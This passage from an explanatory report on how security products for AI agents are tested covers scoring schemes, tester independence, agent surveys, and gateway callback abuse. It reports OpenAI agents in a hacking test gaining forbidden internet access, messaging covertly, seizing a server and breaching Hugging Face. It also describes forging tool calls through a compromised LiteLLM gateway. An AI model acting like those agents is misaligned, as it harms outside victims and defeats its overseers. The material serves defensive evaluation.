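Leaving out refusals also makes comparisons unfair when products check for attacks at different points. The product in the example checks tool calls, so the model can refuse an attack before the product checks it. Suppose a second product scans each email before the model reads it. It blocks the same 40 attacks and also 25 of the 30 that the model would have refused. Only five refusals remain to leave out, so the second product scores 65 of 83, or 78%. The same 18 attacks cause harm with either product, but the second scores nine percentage points higher because it blocked attacks that the model would have refused anyway. This conflicts with AMTSO's principle that equal protection should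 earn an equal score.

A tester can avoid this by using the run with the product off as the starting point for both. If 58 of the 88 scenarios cause harm in a typical run without a product, and 18 do with either product on, each has reduced the harm by

$$\frac{58-18}{58} \approx 69\%$$

In its draft, AMTSO already asks for most of the data needed for this calculation, but it does not prescribe the formula or set how often an attack must succeed in the baseline to count as valid. A laboratory could also largely avoid the problem by keeping only scenarios the model never refuses, but it would have fewer attacks and would learn little about how the product and the model work together.

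These percentages also give every attack the same weight. AMTSO asks testers to classify each scenario by severity, but says the first version of the guidelines may treat all scenarios equally, with weights added later. The ten missed attacks in the example could be ten harmless calendar entries or ten stolen passwords, so a buyer needs a list of the missed attacks as well as the total.

### Ordinary work and the published report

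AMTSO wants laboratories to include legitimate tasks alongside the attacks, and to choose tasks that look risky. Its examples include an analyst who exports many records to an approved internal destination and a developer who asks the agent to scan code for exposed passwords. These tasks are harder for a product to judge than a request for a weather forecast, because the same tool calls could be part of an attack.

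The laboratory might prepare 50 such tasks, of which three fail with the product off. If the product interrupts five of the remaining 47, its false-positive rate for whole tasks is about 11%. AMTSO says this figure should not be merged into an overall attack score. A breakdown by type of work is even more useful, since five interrupted exports would affect different customers than five interrupted web summaries. Because the tasks are deliberately awkward, the 11% probably overstates the rate in ordinary use.

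A product can also disrupt work by causing delays and requiring extra approvals. AMTSO suggests measuring the same work with the product off, with it only monitoring, and with blocking or approval prompts switched on. A one-second delay may be tolerable before a large payment but irritating after every chat message.

The published report then has to contain enough for readers to judge the result. AMTSO's minimum includes:

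- the product's version, settings and place in the system
- the agent software, the model and the tools
- the number of scenarios in each category and where they came from
- the definitions of the outcomes, with detection and prevention results for each category
- false positives, known refusals by the model and any effects on users
- departures from the published method and known limits of the test environment

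Laboratories should keep the raw prompts, tool records and logs long enough to settle disputes with vendors. They may withhold details that would help attackers, so readers can't always repeat a test exactly, but they can see whether it used the model and agent software they run. AMTSO warns that results may not transfer to other models, releases or agent software.

The draft leaves each laboratory to choose the mix of attacks, the number of repeats and how to treat severity, so two laboratories could both follow it and give the same product quite different scores.

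### How much of SecureIQLab's test concerns agents

SecureIQLab finished its test plan in March 2026, three months before AMTSO's draft guidelines for agents appeared. *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (SecureIQLab, 2026) claims compliance with AMTSO's Testing Protocol Standard, an older set of rules for announcing and conducting any security test. The label "AMTSO-compliant" on SecureIQLab's results therefore does not mean that the laboratory followed the guidelines for agents.

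The plan has 24 attack scenarios and eight false-positive scenarios. Most of the attack scenarios concern chatbots and applications that look up documents to answer questions. The attack scenarios include toxic answers, invented academic references, payment-card numbers typed into a prompt and floods of requests. One of the 24, "Excessive Agency", tests whether the product stops unsafe plugin actions caused by manipulated model output. Even this scenario's stated aim is to check controls on particular capabilities, not to evaluate the whole system that runs an agent.

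A broader count would add two scenarios on indirect prompt injection and two on shell commands or database queries that the model writes, because these cover parts of an attack on an agent. That would bring the total to five of 24. The plan excludes standalone firewalls for agents and for MCP, whose vendors make the most direct claims about agents.

None of the eight false-positive scenarios requires an agent to act. They use material such as security training texts, order numbers that resemble passwords and long documents to summarise. One is a request to explain a system administrator's command, with a note that nobody will run it. A product could pass all eight and still block an authorised export of customer records.

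SecureIQLab gives each attack result one of four scores:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocked and logged | 100% |
| Blocked without a useful log | 75% |
| Logged but not blocked | 25% |
| Neither blocked nor logged | 0% |

If the product in the worked example logged every attack it blocked, it would score $(40 \times 100\% + 8 \times 25\%)/58$, or about 72%. If it blocked the same 40 without logging any, it would score about 55%. This penalty gives vendors a reason to produce usable records.

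A single score for prevention and logging can hide how many attacks succeed. A product that blocks every attack but logs none scores 75%. A product that blocks and logs three quarters of the attacks and completely misses the rest gets the same score, even though one in four attacks succeeds. SecureIQLab promises to document which tests each product passed, partly passed and failed, so buyers can check those results before comparing totals.

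The four scores also have no category for a model that refuses by itself. In the worked example, the product would get 48% of the available marks over all 88 scenarios if the 30 refusals were scored as failures to block or log, and 73% if they were scored as silent blocks. The plan doesn't describe a run with the product switched off. Its "baseline configuration" is the vendor's recommended default settings, and an initial trial checks that the product is connected and enforces simple rules.

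Testing products with their default settings prevents vendors from tuning them to the test and measures the setup that many customers will first install. It may also cause extra false alarms in products with strict defaults, such as Check Point's Lakera, one of 18 products that SecureIQLab considered.

SecureIQLab plans to run each test case several times, using automated scripts and people who try evasive techniques. SecureIQLab (2026) also describes its test platform as a set of AI agents that generate and run scenarios in real time and learn from each engagement. This could produce newer attacks than a fixed list, but the last product tested could face a better attacker than the first unless the laboratory saves the generated attacks and uses the same ones on every product.

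### NSS Labs' broader programme

NSS Labs (2026), another testing laboratory, released its methodology for "AI Protection Systems" in April. One of its eight areas is the security of agents and their tool calls; others include prompt injection, data theft and the product's effect on speed. The attacks include misuse of tools and APIs. Agents are more prominent here than in SecureIQLab's plan, but they may not account for an eighth of the attacks, because the areas may differ in size.

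NSS Labs defines the products it tests as systems that operate outside the model, application or agent. On a plain reading, this definition excludes controls built into the agent software, which AMTSO's draft includes. Neither NSS Labs' public summary nor SecureIQLab's scenario list mentions callback abuse.

NSS Labs says its programme runs hundreds of thousands of attack variations, but its announcement doesn't give the number of techniques behind them.

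The laboratory tests each product on the features its vendor documents publicly, and it doesn't aim to name a single winner. A buyer could use the results to find products that cover each other's gaps. An overall score would be a poor guide to which product best protects a mail assistant, and the results for tool calls would matter more.

### What the laboratories have published

SecureIQLab scheduled its main testing for May and June 2026 and publication for 20 July. SecureIQLab (2026) had promised results in time for Black Hat USA, a large security conference. On 17 July, AMTSO (2026) noted a backlog of overdue tests in its calendar but did not name the laboratories. A news search in October 2026 found no product results from SecureIQLab's AI security programme or from NSS Labs' programme, though it may have missed a report with little press coverage. An NSS Labs report covered by SecurityBrief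 UK recommends independent, adversarial testing, and safeguards for agents are one of its main topics.

SecureIQLab published results from a different programme around August, on cloud services that protect websites and APIs. It sent 1,608 attack payloads and 1,487 benign requests to 12 products. Nine products scored 100% on prompt injection, and the lowest score was 35%. The test doesn't show which of those nine is best, and a perfect score on prepared payloads is weak evidence that a product would stop attackers who adapt. SecureIQLab also left the AI results out of its overall security score, so a product could rank well overall while stopping few prompt injections.

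## Who pays for a test, who sees the cases and who may publish

A laboratory can build and score its attacks carefully and still mislead buyers, for instance if a vendor chose the competitors or had the right to withhold a bad score. Test reports usually cover such matters with the word "independent", which is too vague to check. It helps to ask narrower questions:

| Question | What can go wrong |
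|---|---|
| Who pays for the test? | The laboratory may want the payer's next order |
| Who chooses the products? | Strong rivals may be missing |
| Who writes the attacks, and who sees them beforehand? | A vendor can prepare its product for those attacks |
| Who configures the products? | One product may run with better settings than the others |
| Who settles disputes? | Complaints may remove only the attacks that a product missed |
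| Who decides what to publish? | Poor results may disappear |

A test can be independent in who pays for it, who sees the cases or who may publish without being independent in all three. A laboratory might fund a test itself but show vendors the attacks a month early, or take a vendor's money but keep the attacks secret.

### Funding, secrecy and public notice

SecureIQLab describes its AI security test as non-commissioned, meaning that no vendor paid to have its product tested. BriefGlance's *AI Firewall Security Validation Initiative to Disrupt Vendor Claims*, a news summary, adds that the laboratory funds the whole test. SecureIQLab also advertises that no vendor designed the criteria. If these claims are true, the arrangement removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

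Self-funding a comparison doesn't remove every financial tie, because the laboratory also evaluates single products together with their vendors. F5 published one such evaluation of its AI Guardrails, which blocked 19,356 of 19,679 malicious inputs (98.36%). If vendors pay for these evaluations, the laboratory may have to criticise its own customers in a self-funded comparison. A laboratory can address this by disclosing who paid for the test and all the income it receives from the vendors it tests.

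NSS Labs doesn't let vendors see its AI test cases in full beforehand, so they can't tune their products to the exact attacks. NSS Labs (2026) named Keysight, which makes test equipment, as lead partner for developing and running the test, and invited vendors and corporate buyers to comment on a draft of the method. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails, supported the laboratory's white paper on the subject. Readers should know about this support before using the results to choose between their products, although it gives the companies no control over a test.

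Under AMTSO's Testing Protocol Standard, the laboratory gives public notice of a test and posts its plan, so vendors can respond before the results appear. AMTSO's public record of the AI test, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), dates the notice to 23 March 2026 and the start of the test to 4 April. Anyone can use such a record to check whether a laboratory published the results of a test it announced.

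The standard doesn't make AMTSO a guarantor of the plan's contents, and the plan states that SecureIQLab is solely responsible for them. AMTSO's members also have an interest in the rules. Vendors want fair tests of their products, and laboratories want tests that they can afford to run and that vendors will accept. Their knowledge makes the rules more practical, but neither group bears the consequences when a customer buys the wrong product.

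### What happens when only the passes appear

Suppose ten vendors each enter one product in a test, and a product must stop at least two thirds of the attacks to pass. Three products pass, stopping 90%, 80% and 70%. The other seven stop 60%, 55%, 50%, 45%, 40%, 35% and 25%. If the laboratory publishes only the three passes, every published figure is correct, but a buyer sees an average of 80% when the average for all ten is 55%. A buyer whose current product isn't on the list can't tell whether it narrowly failed, failed badly or never entered.

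In some of its tests, the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives names only the products that passed. One is AV-Comparatives' *Process Injection Certification Test 2026* (2026), which covers a technique in which an attacker runs malicious code inside another program. To pass, a product has to prevent or detect at least two thirds of the scenarios without a false alarm. The laboratory reports broad participation and "only a very limited number" of passes. AV-Comparatives (2026) also named only the passing products in a test of how well products detect a 14-stage attack. The press release, which says "There is no cherry-picking", lists nine certified products but doesn't give the total number tested.

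When a tester doesn't name the products that failed, giving the number of entrants partly makes up for the missing information. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products passed another of its tests, so readers know how hard it was to pass, though the release doesn't name the three that failed.

The laboratory has a reasonable argument for this policy. Vendors that fail get detailed feedback and can improve without public embarrassment, and some would probably not enter otherwise. But it also affects what later certificates mean. In 2027 AV-Comparatives will offer vendors a private run of the 2026 process-injection cases, before the next public certification in 2028. If the 2028 cases closely resemble the 2026 ones, a pass will partly measure how well a vendor prepared.

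Selective publication does more harm when a vendor can commission one test after another. If a mediocre product has a one-in-three chance of passing each test, its chance of passing at least one of three separate tests is $1-(2/3)^3$, or about 70%. A vendor allowed to withhold the failures would therefore probably get a certificate to advertise. Public registration before each test would expose the withheld failures, because those tests would be registered but have no published result.

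NSS Labs has shown what happens when a laboratory names the failures. In November 2025 NSS Labs and its non-profit partner CyberRatings.org published results for seven firewalls, whose scores for security effectiveness ranged from 46.37% to 99.59%. Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks received a rating of "Caution" because attackers could disguise traffic to get past their products. Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks developed fixes and asked for a retest, and twenty days after the first results both had a rating of "Recommended". Customers got a warning and, from two of the vendors, a quick repair. (The same man, Vikram Phatak, was chief executive of both organisations, so the non-profit isn't an outside check on the laboratory.)

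### MITRE's evaluations and the vendors that left

The security industry has experimented with open publication for longer. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that real attackers use. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE copies the methods of a known group of attackers and records which steps each product detects. These evaluations test products that protect ordinary computers and cloud accounts, not AI agents, but they raise all the questions in the table above.

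MITRE (2025) publishes every participant's results but doesn't rank the participants. The results are raw counts for each step of the attack, so vendors calculate their own percentages. CrowdStrike (2025) announced 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives in the 2025 round. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that several of the eleven participants advertised perfect scores in particular categories. It also quotes Allie Mellen of the research firm Forrester, who had warned a year earlier that a vendor claiming 100% has probably shown only part of its results, used settings that nobody would run in practice or treated the exercise as a contest.

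Outsiders can check such claims against the raw counts. *EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, counted the 2025 detections again under two strict rules. A detection counted only if the product identified what the attacker was doing and how, and the vendor hadn't first changed the configuration. Three products detected 89 or 90 of the 90 steps without a false alarm. The median product detected 33 and the weakest 10. A total score would have hidden that one product detected 23 of 28 steps in a malware scenario but none under these rules in the scenario that involved cloud services and stolen identities.

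IT-Administrator also calls the evaluation an open-book test. MITRE names the attacker months ahead, and vendors can adjust their products before and during the run, though MITRE marks any detection that follows a change. MITRE's technical lead, Lex Crumpton, says in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that vendors receive a document setting out the scope but don't know which of the techniques in it MITRE will use. Both descriptions can be true, since preparing for a known attacker is much easier than preparing for an unknown one, even if some details stay secret.

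Participation in the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations fell from about 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that the decision let Microsoft concentrate on its security programme and on new products. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks gave similar reasons, and Palo Alto Networks added that its product had detected 100% of techniques in the previous two rounds.

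Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) gives other explanations. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that participation takes a lot of staff time. He also conceded that MITRE may have made that year's test too hard and had let its forum for discussing each round with vendors lapse. A ManageEngine product manager cited the alert count, which MITRE introduced in 2024, and the new cloud scenario. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, which did take part, called the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity. Vendors may also have feared a bad result, but there is no direct evidence of this, and buyers shouldn't treat a vendor's absence as a failure.

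MITRE has since changed its approach. In February 2026 it formed an advisory council to secure the long-term future of ATT&CK and its evaluations. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* described the earlier rounds as a collaboration without scores. According to MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026), the 2026 round will have "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". At least one smaller vendor, Field Effect (2026), says it will take part.

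SE Labs, a British laboratory, is attracting large vendors to PIVOT, a rival to MITRE's programme. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) lists Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos as participants, so at least one company that left MITRE's 2025 round is still willing to take part in outside tests. SE Labs expects to publish in January 2027, after giving its evidence to analysts at Gartner and Forrester. Vendors also see results before publication so that they can fix weaknesses. Buyers can compare the companies that announced their participation in September with those named in January, and ask about any that are missing.

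### Licences and lawsuits

A laboratory that pays for its own test may still not be allowed to publish the results. Some software licences forbid customers to disclose benchmark results without the vendor's consent. This is often called a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose benchmark in the early 1980s showed Oracle's database performing poorly.

Security vendors have used these clauses too. In 2020 Palo Alto Networks told a competitor, Orca Security, to withdraw videos comparing their products, citing a term in its end-user agreement against publishing benchmark, performance or comparison tests. Yet its own website announces that Palo Alto Networks "dominates testing" in a SecureIQLab comparison of cloud firewalls. A vendor that can advertise good results and block the publication of bad ones gets the same selective record as one that publishes only the tests it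 passes.

Courts don't always accept contract terms that restrict the publication of test results. In 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from using a clause that barred customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without the company's approval.

AWS's service terms, which apply to AI products such as Bedrock Guardrails, have been milder. A customer may publish a benchmark if it includes everything needed to repeat it, and AWS may benchmark the customer's products in return. The disclosure requirement also helps readers, because it covers details such as policy settings, which are missing from the DKnownAI comparison. Terms change, so a tester has to check the current version before starting.

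In February 2017 CrowdStrike sued the testing laboratory NSS Labs to stop it from publishing a test of CrowdStrike's Falcon product. NSS Labs had earlier tested Falcon privately for CrowdStrike, then obtained it through a reseller for a public comparison. CrowdStrike said this broke its terms. The judge refused to block publication, and the report appeared. The two companies settled in 2019, and NSS Labs withdrew the Falcon results. It stated that the test had been incomplete and that it had not properly configured Falcon with its preventive functions switched on. A statement made as part of a settlement is weaker evidence than a court's finding, but this one supports CrowdStrike's complaint.

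In 2018 NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO under US competition law. It alleged that vendors had conspired to restrict independent tests and to refuse to deal with laboratories that didn't follow AMTSO's new standard. AMTSO and the vendors denied this, and NSS Labs dropped what remained of the case in 2019 without a trial. The original company closed in 2020, and the present NSS Labs is a relaunch. The lawsuit didn't establish whether AMTSO had acted improperly, but the worry behind it is reasonable, because a rule that lets vendors correct a tester's mistakes could also let them obstruct a tester they dislike.

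### Evidence that payment changes findings

People in the industry argue about whether paid testers are biased, mostly without data, but there is good evidence from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, where the law required heavily polluting factories to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions.

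The experiment covered 473 factories. About half kept the normal system. For the others, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff repeated the measurements at some factories. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on accuracy.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. The factories they audited also reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because owners could no longer count on a favourable report.

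The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the source of the money and how much from random assignment, repeat measurements or the accuracy bonus. Security tests also differ from pollution audits. A second inspector can check a reading by measuring the same chimney, but two honest laboratories may disagree about what counts as stopping an attack. Security laboratories also publish under their own names and depend on their reputations, which may restrain them more than reputation restrained the auditors. The Gujarat figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often security laboratories bias their results, but they do show that paid inspectors can be wrong on a large scale, nearly always in the client's favour, and that different incentives can correct most of the error.

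Repeat measurement is the easiest part to copy. A second laboratory could rerun a random tenth of the attacks on every product and publish any differences. In PIVOT, Gartner and Forrester review the laboratory's evidence, but this is a weaker check than rerunning the attacks. Both firms also sell services to security vendors.

### What vendors can fairly object to

Vendors have good reason to want some involvement. The Falcon dispute shows how a tester can misconfigure a product and then blame it for attacks it was never set up to stop. To prevent this, the laboratory can let each vendor confirm the settings before the test, then record them and allow no changes. But a vendor could choose settings just for the test. IT-Administrator quotes a marketer at the vendor Exabeam who speaks of a "MITRE mode", a configuration that no customer would use in daily work. A laboratory can guard against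 that by testing both the vendor's published default and a tuned configuration, and reporting the results and false alarms for each. Buyers can also use the difference to judge how much skilled work the product needs.

Results also go out of date. Anyone who read only the first NSS Labs firewall report in December 2025 would have had the wrong rating for two products. A laboratory should therefore state the version and date, offer every vendor a prompt retest on the same terms, and keep the old result visible beside the new one. The retest, like a buyer's own trial, needs some attacks that the vendor hasn't seen.

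The complaint that test cases are unrealistic is harder to settle. IT-Administrator notes that MITRE's test network is small and tidy, without the old systems and accumulated exceptions that cause trouble in real companies. Vendors know such details and can point out an attack that no longer works or a task that no customer would give an agent. Laboratories can ask vendors to comment on a draft of the method, as NSS Labs did, while keeping the attacks secret. The laboratories can then publish the comments and the resulting changes so that buyers see who influenced the test.

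Some faults in a test are found only after it has run, so vendors also need to see the evidence for the attacks their products missed. SecureIQLab planned a period for disputes in June 2026, between its main tests and publication. Such a period can bias the scores, because no vendor will complain about a faulty attack that its product appeared to stop. If a complaint is valid, the laboratory should remove the attack from every product's results and check the other attacks for the same fault. It also helps if someone outside the laboratory decides disputes the two sides can't resolve, and if the report lists each removed attack with the reason. A vendor that still disagrees should be able to publish its reply next to the result, but not to have the result removed.

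## Surveys of deployed agents and reports of real attacks

When nobody has published a credible test of a product, buyers can still use surveys, which record what companies disclose about the security of deployed agents, and incident reports, which describe real attacks. Neither provides a detection rate, but both can help a buyer or tester decide what to ask and what to test.

### What developers disclose about their agents

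*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, such as its tools, approval steps and safety tests, using only information that was public by 31 December 2025. They didn't attack or benchmark the agents. At least one other researcher checked each entry. Developers had four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four developers gave substantive comments.

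Researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents they surveyed. They found documented testing for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The other four agents fall into neither group. Even when a developer mentions an outside test, readers may learn little from it. For example, HubSpot's Breeze agents went through penetration testing, in which a security firm tries to break in, but the researchers found no published method or results.

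A document review measures disclosure, not protection. In the Index, "none found" means that the researchers found no public information, while "none" means that they confirmed an absence. Some of the 23 agents may therefore have passed a demanding test that the developer kept confidential. A developer can also disclose a great deal about an agent that attackers can still hijack. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, yet it was also one of eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. (Researchers may simply examine well-known agents more closely.)

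The Index also covers agents, not the products that protect them. The leading AI companies' safety reports focus on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse, so a documented outside test may not have measured whether anything detects injected instructions.

Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website can check. Six use browser identifiers and addresses that make their traffic look like a person's. A website's security product that tries to detect attacks by agents therefore can't assume that even legitimate agents will identify themselves.

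### How the AI Risk Quadrant arrived at 17%

A larger survey covers 100 agents in ten classes, from coding tools to voice assistants. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, report that public evidence supports only 17% of the points they awarded for defences. They gave each agent up to three points for each of five kinds of defence: input filters, isolation, limits on actions, output filters and monitoring. The published method, from the security company Adversa AI, limits the points according to the evidence for each defence:

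| Best evidence for the defence | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Published research on it, or code that anyone can inspect | 3 |
| Technical documentation from the vendor | 2 |
| Inference from the agent's design | 1 |
| None | 0 |

AI models collect the public evidence and calculate the scores. People review the outputs the system flags and approve the final list. As with the Index, nobody attacks the agents.

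These limits affect the survey's other results too. An agent needs at least seven of the 15 points to count as well defended. If its vendor publishes nothing about its defences and no outsider has studied them, the agent can get at most one point in each of the five categories, so it counts as poorly defended however good its controls are. The survey's best-known result, that only 11% of agents are both capable and well defended, therefore partly reflects what vendors publish.

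The 17% figure can also overstate how much testing has been done. Inspectable code counts as public evidence even if nobody has tried to defeat it, and so does documented compliance with a security standard. Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a vendor's certificates and its agent's defences when they excluded monitoring. They explain that the audits behind these certificates examine the company and its procedures, not the agent.

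The survey's monitoring scores are the closest it comes to measuring detection. They credit a vendor for having logs, alerts and a response process, but don't measure how often an attack sets off an alert. The survey reports that 37% of the agents score well on logging and monitoring but poorly on the other four kinds of defence. Another 38% can complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could react.

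### From missing evidence to impossible verification

Adversa AI, which led the survey, sells attack testing and runtime security for agents, so it benefits if buyers conclude that their existing defences are unproven. All three lead writers list Adversa as an affiliation. The contributors include employees of Cisco and CrowdStrike, which also sell security products, and people from OWASP and the US standards agency NIST. Adversa publishes its formulas and rules, so readers can check how it reached a score, but the survey still isn't independent of the market it describes.

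The company's description of the result also changed. *The AI risk quadrant for agents* (Sergey, 2026), Adversa's launch post of 3 June, described 83% of claimed defences as "not publicly verifiable". The next day's press release, *AIRQ* (Adversa AI, 2026), said that 83% of vendors' security claims "cannot be independently verified". Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* used a more careful phrase, "lack independent verification", and quoted Neelou's explanation that verification here means evidence from public sources, not confidential documents.

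Shah's test of closed commercial guardrails showed that a claim without public evidence may still be easy to check. The press release also changed the unit, from points that Adversa had awarded to claims that vendors had made. The same happens in the survey's own one-minute summary, which says that most claimed defences "can't be verified".

SecurityWeek added another error with its headline, *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked*, which could lead a buyer to think that somebody had attacked the agents. Adversa tested none of them, and it found public evidence for 17% of the defence points it awarded.

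### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during an internal test of the agents' hacking ability. The incident provides an unusually detailed record of alarms and how people responded to them. The agents attacked ordinary systems, so it doesn't show how well products detect prompt injection.

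Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access two days later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had identified the attacker as an autonomous AI agent but did not know who was running it.

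OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes four occasions on which its own staff or tools noticed something wrong:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an internal message board and gaining forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages this way in late June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program probes many network connections | Responders traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
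| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a server that supplied software to the agents | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, and took the server offline; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | OpenAI investigated and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI's time to detection depends on which event it is measured from. The port-sweep alert came one day after agents first took control of the software server, but staff took another eight days to discover how serious the intrusion was. The alert that led OpenAI to discover its own role came eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems and six days after the attack ended. A vendor with this record could truthfully advertise detection "within one day", although the most damaging part of the attack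 came after the port-sweep alert.

OpenAI says that agents triggered the 19 July alert through separate activity on its internal systems, not through the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the attack only from Hugging Face, whose investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The June alert was correct, and responders traced it to its source, but they let the test continue. They probably found that decision easier because a port sweep is unremarkable in a test that asks agents to hack things. Judging whether the decision was careless would require knowing how many similar alerts staff had handled that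 month and how many had turned out to be harmless.

The two companies also had to combine their evidence to understand what had happened. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords or access keys among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Until then, Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom, and OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave but did not know whom they had attacked. A product that monitors only the victim's network or only the attacker's has the same limitation.

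Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events after the breach. Good records made this investigation possible, but recording an attack is different from detecting it, and the count doesn't show how many events set off an alarm.

According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, AI providers' guardrails hindered the investigation because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face instead analysed the logs with an openly released model on its own hardware. A false alarm is especially harmful when it blocks the people investigating an attack, so a test could include such an investigation among its legitimate tasks.

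### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports include only attacks that someone noticed, so they over-represent conspicuous ones. OpenAI's agents swept ports and generated enough traffic to bring down a server. A slower or more careful attacker would have given the company fewer chances to notice.

Neelou and colleagues report that confirmed attacks in the wild mostly involve connectors, software packages and online marketplaces for add-ons, while most examples of an injected instruction leading to a harmful action come from laboratories. Attackers may use injections less often, but injections may also be harder to recognise in logs because many agents, according to the same survey, act under their user's identity.

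Reports rarely give buyers enough information to credit or blame a product. OpenAI's account of the alerts mentions only "a cybersecurity monitoring tool", without a brand, version or settings. Even if the product were named, buyers could learn little from one incident about how it performs elsewhere, and nothing about how many false alarms it usually raises.

OpenAI also claims that the guardrails it uses in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The agents ran without those guardrails, so the incident can't confirm the claim. A tester could check it by running the recorded actions through the guardrails, along with a large amount of legitimate security research, and publishing the detections and the false alarms.

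Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, avoid the problem of unnoticed attacks because the tester can record every action. Researchers also use them to measure how far an AI model can get through a network. If the range has no defences, the result shows only what the model can do unopposed. To test detection, the range must include security products or human defenders, and the tester must record their alarms.

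### Turning an incident into a test scenario

Incident reports are more useful as a source of test scenarios, since they describe sequences of actions that a tester might not have invented. For example, a tester could base a scenario on the alert of 27 June by giving several agents an authorised hacking exercise in an isolated network, with a server that supplies software packages. In the harmless version, the agents sweep ports inside the permitted area and download packages. In the malicious version, they also use the server to exchange stolen access keys and reach a simulated outside company. A product that flags every port sweep would detect the attack but also interrupt the authorised exercise.

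The tester should record when the first alarm comes and which action caused it. An alarm before the agents reach the outside company gives defenders a chance to prevent the harm, while one eight days later mainly helps investigators. The tester could also show the alarms from both versions to security analysts who don't know which is which, and ask whether they would stop the agents. Their answers would show whether an alarm contains enough information to act on, which counting alarms can't do.

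Testers can draw scenarios from compromises of AI gateways in the same way. Baseline validation is especially important here because developers may have fixed the original flaws. Vendors can read incident reports too, and a product could pass by recognising one famous attack, so the tester should vary the order, timing and tools instead of replaying the published sequence.

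## How callbacks in agent software are abused and what traces this leaves

Developers often need to run their own code at fixed points in an agent's work, for example to record every answer or strip customers' names from every prompt. Agent frameworks and AI gateways provide callbacks for this. Google's Agent Development Kit, for instance, lets developers attach code before and after each call to the model and each call to a tool. Code that runs before the model call can change the request, and code that runs afterwards can replace the model's answer.

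LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives applications a single interface to more than 100 model providers, also lets callbacks run before and after the model call. LaunchDarkly, which sells software for managing application settings, explains how to use them with its own service. On each request, the callback looks up which model and instructions the user should get and rewrites the request to match, then reports usage when the answer comes back. It is therefore normal for callbacks to rewrite traffic without the user seeing it, so a detector can't treat every change as an attack.

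"Callback" has two other common meanings in computing. It can be a web address that one service registers with another to be notified of an event, such as a payment clearing. In network security, it usually means malware contacting its operator. A product that advertises "callback detection" probably looks for such malware, and may do nothing about malicious code in a gateway.

### From administrator rights to a forged tool call

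In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger described "LLM Heist", an attack on the LiteLLM gateway, on his blog, Embrace The Red. An attacker who already has administrator rights on the gateway can reroute traffic, read keys and prompts, and change answers after the model has produced them. A changed answer can contain a forged tool call, which the agent software carries out as if the model had written it.

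A gateway's normal design makes this possible. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the agent's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a separate one to the provider. Every prompt, answer and tool call is therefore readable inside the gateway. The agent also can't verify that a tool call came from the model. According to Airia, which sells a gateway, OpenAI doesn't sign its answers, and Anthropic signs the model's extended reasoning but not its text or tool calls.

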